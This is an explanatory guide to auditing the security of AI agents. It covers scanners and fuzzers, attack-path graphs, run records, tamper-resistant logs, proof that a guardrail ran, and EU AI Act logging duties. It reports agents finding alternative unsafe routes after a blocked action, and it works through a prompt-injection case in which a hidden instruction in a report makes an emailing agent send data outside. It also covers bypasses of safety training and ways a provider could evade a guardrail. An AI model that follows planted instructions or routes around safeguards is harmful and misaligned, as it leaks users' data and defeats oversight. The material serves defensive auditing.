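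A list of common risks helps the auditor avoid leaving out a topic. OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, released one for agents on 9 December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, give its ten entries:

- agent goal hijack
- tool misuse
- identity and privilege abuse
- supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
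- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had taken on the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. The standard describes a common way for agent platforms to apply safety rules at set points in the agent's loop. If frameworks adopt it, operators could move the same rules from one framework to another.

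### Why ordinary code scanners miss these routes

Many developers already use scanners that examine code without running it. Some use taint analysis, which marks data from outsiders as untrusted and follows it through the program. They raise an alarm if the data reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without passing a check.

In an agent, the data passes through a model, which receives the hidden instruction as part of the report and outputs a tool call. The scanner treats the model's reply like the result of any other library function, so it doesn't mark the reply as untrusted unless someone has written a rule for it. The framework then uses the tool name in the reply to choose which code to run. Because it makes this choice at runtime, the scanner may find no link between the model and the email tool.

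Scanners also tend to overlook prompts, because code that adds a user's text to the developer's instructions only joins two strings, which is harmless in most programs. Many also miss the settings for MCP servers, which are usually in data files that they don't interpret.

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMSmith, an earlier scanner for software built on language models, against 35 confirmed flaws. LLMSmith missed 25 of them. It missed nine because it could not follow indirect links like the one between the model and the tool, and the other 16 because its list of dangerous operations had only three functions. A longer list would largely solve the second problem.

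### Agent Audit: reading code and settings

In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) built a scanner that includes rules for agents. It recognises the labels that frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI use to mark a function as a tool, and treats the inputs to those functions as untrusted. It also flags code that puts user text into the developer's instructions, searches for exposed passwords and keys, and reads MCP settings in nine formats.

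The researchers tested Agent Audit on 22 code samples with 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep, a general scanner, found ten and raised no false alarms. Semgrep did worst on MCP settings, where it found nothing, and on exposed credentials, where it found one of 12.

The same researchers wrote the rules and assembled the samples, so Agent Audit probably does better on those samples than on unfamiliar software. It also follows data only within a single function and checks JavaScript and TypeScript much more crudely than Python. Its main advantage is speed. It scanned about 22,000 lines of code in under a second, so developers can run it after every change.

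### AgentFuzz: searching for a request that works

AgentFuzz, the tool Liu and colleagues built, tests a running agent. It first finds the places in the code where the agent could do something sensitive, such as execute a command, and the functions that lead to them. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes an ordinary-sounding request that should make the agent use them. AgentFuzz sends the request, measures how close the agent came to the sensitive operation and rewrites the request to get closer. If a request reaches the operation, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and checks whether that value reaches it too.

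AgentFuzz examined 828 sensitive operations in 20 open-source agents with web services and found 34 flaws in 14 of the agents. The researchers confirmed all 34 by hand. They also reviewed 83 operations in which AgentFuzz had found nothing, and discovered one real flaw. Triggering it took two messages, because the agent stored the harmful text from the first and used it only after the second.

Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 97% of the flaws, but that counts only known flaws. If one in 83 of the remaining operations also has a flaw, AgentFuzz missed about ten and found closer to 77%. This estimate is very rough because the sample contained only one case.

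For 14 of the 34 flaws, the researchers had to get past the model's instructions or safety training before they could do real harm, and they succeeded every time. They observed that agent developers often tell the model to reject dangerous requests where ordinary code could check the input. An auditor who finds a rule only in the prompt should record it as unenforced.

### AgentLens: a graph of the agent

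Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, combine reading the code with running the agent. Their tool, AgentLens, builds a graph, which is a set of points with links between them:

1. Each point is a component, such as the model, a tool or a memory store. Each link shows that one component calls another, passes data to it or controls when it runs.
2. AgentLens attaches possible weaknesses to the components. It takes some from public vulnerability records and finds others by having an AI coding agent search the code for risks based on OWASP's list.
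3. It also attaches the agent's existing guardrails, such as permission checks and approval gates.
4. It searches the graph for paths that start where outside text can enter and end at a sensitive operation, and removes near-duplicates.
5. For each remaining path, a language model writes a test conversation of up to five turns. AgentLens runs it on the agent with the guardrails in place and checks whether a security violation really occurred.

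In the emailing agent, one path would run from the quarterly report through the file reader and the model to the email tool. The approval gate would be attached to the email tool, so the test would show whether the gate stops an email to a stranger.

An auditor with little time can rank the paths:

*priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length*

A path's severity is the sum of the severities of its weaknesses, and its length is the number of components in it. AgentLens divides each by the highest value among all the paths, so both run from 0 to 1. It ranks short paths with serious weaknesses first. Lv and colleagues had time to test every path, so their results don't show how well this ranking works.

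The researchers tested five open-source coding agents, including Aider and Cline. AgentLens produced 70 paths and confirmed 44 flaws, and auditing each agent took about 40 minutes. Nobody knows how many flaws these agents have in total, so the researchers also tested AgentLens on 20 known flaws in OpenClaw. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens uses, found at most two when it worked alone, so the model had probably not just memorised the public records.

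| Tool | Test | Confirmed flaws | False alarms | Known misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 42 known flaws in 22 samples | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Agent Audit | 42 known flaws in 22 samples | 40 | 6 | 2 |
| LLMSmith | 20 agents with web services | 10 | 332 | 25 |
| AgentFuzz | 20 agents with web services | 34 | 0 | 1 |
| AgentLens | 20 known flaws in OpenClaw | 15 | 0 | 5 |

Results from different tests in the table are not comparable, but Lv and colleagues ran three of the tools on the same software. In Langflow, AgentLens found 11 confirmed flaws, AgentFuzz three and Agent Audit none. In Aider, AgentLens found eight, AgentFuzz none and Agent Audit three. Some of Agent Audit's alarms were for harmless dummy keys in test files. AgentFuzz found nothing in Aider because none of its 30 starting requests reached a sensitive operation.

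This comparison favours AgentLens, but AgentLens's developers ran the comparison and chose Aider as one of the two targets. The results also vary between runs. When the researchers generated new tests for Aider five times from the same graph, AgentLens found seven flaws in most runs and eight in at least one, so a single audit can miss a flaw that another would catch.

It makes sense to run a fast scanner after every change and, before each release, a slower tool that runs the agent. A person who knows what the agent is for is still needed, because all three tools look for security flaws, and a false profit figure in a summary may not involve one.

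### Checking the settings

Many controls exist in the code but are off by default, such as LangGraph's strict loading mode and user approval in Microsoft's framework. Ge found the same in OpenClaw's code in March 2026, where the sandbox was off by default. Add-on skills declared their own permissions, and no code checked that the skills kept to them.

The auditor should read the settings from the running agent, since the copy in the code repository may be out of date. Agent Audit checks MCP servers for broad file access, missing logins, missing sandboxes and unverified sources. It can also connect to a running server and read its tool descriptions without using the tools. All six of its false alarms came from rules about MCP settings, so a person has to review what it flags.

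### Testing the assembled agent

Controls that work on their own can fail when combined. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. In one study, software blocked 94% of unsafe actions by customer service agents, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. After the software blocked an action, the agents often found another unsafe route. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

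They recommend judging the whole task with the safe success rate:

*safe success rate = tasks completed correctly without breaking a safety rule ÷ all tasks*

An agent that refuses everything scores zero on this measure, although it would do perfectly on a count of blocked attacks.

To test the emailing agent, the auditor needs a copy with a fake mailbox and should confirm that the copy can't reach real systems. Its test reports should include both ordinary ones and ones that contain a hidden instruction. The auditor should also reject an email, stop a run halfway, resume one the next day, and switch off the guardrail's model to see whether emails still go out. In each case, the fake mail server's log shows what the agent sent, even if the agent's written reply doesn't.

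An approval step needs its own tests because it may not cover the dangerous part of an action. AgentLens found such a flaw (CVE-2026-10177) in Aider, which asked the user to confirm before it fetched a web page but did not check whether the address belonged to an internal service. A user could reasonably approve what looked like a link to documentation and expose cloud settings.

Because models give varying answers, one successful run proves little. If an agent passes all of *n* independent runs, the highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with this result satisfies

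*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After 30 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. It takes about 300 clean runs to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. Both estimates apply only to attacks like those in the test, and a determined attacker will try others.

The tests also have to cover failures such as resource exhaustion. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, a tool that looks for flaws that let a request use up an agent's computing resources. It found 36 of these flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. An auditor who tested only for stolen data and forbidden actions could have missed them all.

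### What a run record should contain

Run records show what happened in real use, which can include situations the auditor didn't think to test. A useful record lets someone who wasn't there work out what the agent tried to do, which rule applied, who approved the action and what actually happened.

Suppose the quarterly report contains a hidden instruction to send the summary to an outside address, and the model follows it after preparing the legitimate email. The record could look like this:

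| Field | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:06 | 14:07 |
| Versions | Model 5.2, framework 1.1.4, prompt and settings 31 | The same |
| Text the model had received | The developer's instructions, the employee's request, the quarterly report | The same |
| Requested action | Email the summary to the finance team | Email the summary to an outside address |
| Permission decision | Allowed if the employee approves | Refused, as the recipient is not on the approved list |
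| Approver | The employee, at 14:09, for this text and recipient | None, as the request never reached the employee |
| Actual effect | The mail server delivered one message to one recipient | The mail server has no such message |

Ideally, the record would show which instruction led to each request. Software can record where each piece of text came from, but it can't reliably determine which piece made the model act. In this example, the employee never mentioned an outside address, so an investigator would check the report next. Logging a hash of the report would let the investigator confirm that they have the version the agent read, without putting another copy of a confidential document in the log.

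The refused request belongs in the record even though no email went out, because it is the operator's first sign that someone has tampered with the report.

The last row should come from the mail server. If the agent had used postmark-mcp, the add-on that secretly copied emails to its developer, the email tool would have reported an ordinary success, but the mail server's record could have shown the extra recipient.

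### Why records belong outside the agent

An agent's log is least reliable after a compromise, when the operator most needs it, because hostile code inside the agent can tamper with it. Ge found that OpenClaw kept its log in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete entries.

Ge recommends a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones, with a copy in storage that blocks deletion for a set period. In Ge's prototype, the log, the sandbox and the identity checks between agents together added only about 18 milliseconds to each tool call.

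A log like this protects only existing entries, so a compromised agent could still add false ones or leave some out. The permission gateway and the mail server should therefore write their own records, using accounts the agent can't access. The auditor can then compare the two. An email in the mail server's log with no matching decision at the gateway means something bypassed the gateway or a record is missing.

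### Proof that a guardrail ran

A company that uses another company's agent usually can't inspect its records, so it has to take the provider's word that a guardrail is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, offer a way to check:

1. The provider puts an open-source guardrail, and the program that carries messages to and from the agent, into a trusted execution environment. This is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, including from the provider.
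2. The hardware platform calculates a hash of this program. The provider then loads the agent itself, which can stay private.
3. For each request, the program runs the agent with the guardrail and calculates a second hash, from the request and the response.
4. The platform signs a statement that contains both hashes.
5. The customer checks the signature, compares the first hash with one calculated from the published code, and compares the second with the messages the customer sent and received.

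If the provider removes or changes the guardrail, the first hash no longer matches. In tests with OpenClaw, Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code ten times and the signed statement and the response 100 times each, and the checks caught every change. The system made the guardrail and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. It needed a computer that cost about 18 times as much per hour as one that could run OpenClaw normally, though both cost less than 20 cents an hour.

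A valid proof doesn't show that the guardrail made the right decision. In the experiments, one guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content. A customer who received unsafe content it missed would still get a valid proof. A dishonest provider can also study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets past it. Build attestations have a similar limit, since they show where a file came from but not that it is harmless.

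The customer also has to trust the cloud provider to measure the program honestly and, in these experiments, the outside service that ran the guardrail's model. If the private agent can run its own code inside the protected area, it might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest loading only prompts that cannot run as code.

The method is most useful against a provider that falsely advertises a guardrail or leaves it out by mistake. A company auditing its own agent can get most of the benefit more easily by running the guardrail in a separate program that keeps its own log.

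### When a change calls for new tests

An audit applies to one combination of model, framework, tools and prompts. The same model can score very differently in another scaffold, so the operator can't assume old results still apply after changing any part of that combination.

| Change | What may be different | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Refusals, choice of tools, response to hidden instructions | All tests of the agent's behaviour, including ordinary tasks |
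| Framework version | Default settings, what guardrails cover, how saved runs load | The settings check, the approval, stop and resume tests, and a sample of the behaviour tests |
| New tool or wider permission | Which actions the agent can combine | The tracing of paths, and tests that use the new tool with the old ones |
| Tool description | When the model chooses the tool | A reading of the new text, and tests of tool choice and hidden instructions |
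| Prompt or order of steps | Refusals, and what information each step receives | All tests of the agent's behaviour |
| Guardrail model or threshold | Missed attacks and false alarms | A test on labelled examples of both attacks and legitimate calls |

A small correction to a prompt may need only a few tests, but the operator should decide this based on what the change could affect, not on its size. For example, adding one word to a list of permitted tools can matter more than rewriting the greeting.

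An urgent security fix shouldn't wait for every test. The operator can run the short set, install the fix and complete the other tests afterwards.

A deployed agent can change without the operator's involvement, because a provider may update a hosted model under the same name or the owner of a remote MCP server may change its code. Running a small set of tests every day can reveal a large change in behaviour. Agent Audit can also save an approved set of MCP settings and report later differences, but this won't detect new code on a remote server.

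### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require some of this record-keeping for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that only emails summaries of financial reports would probably not count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively.

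These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, dated to 27 July 2026 in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as toys, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the date as 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards companies need for compliance were late.

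For most high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not list the fields a log must contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough, because many serious failures come from how people delegate work to a system and oversee it. Regulators may settle on a narrower interpretation, but it takes little extra work for a developer already building a run record to add the approver's name and exactly what that person approved.
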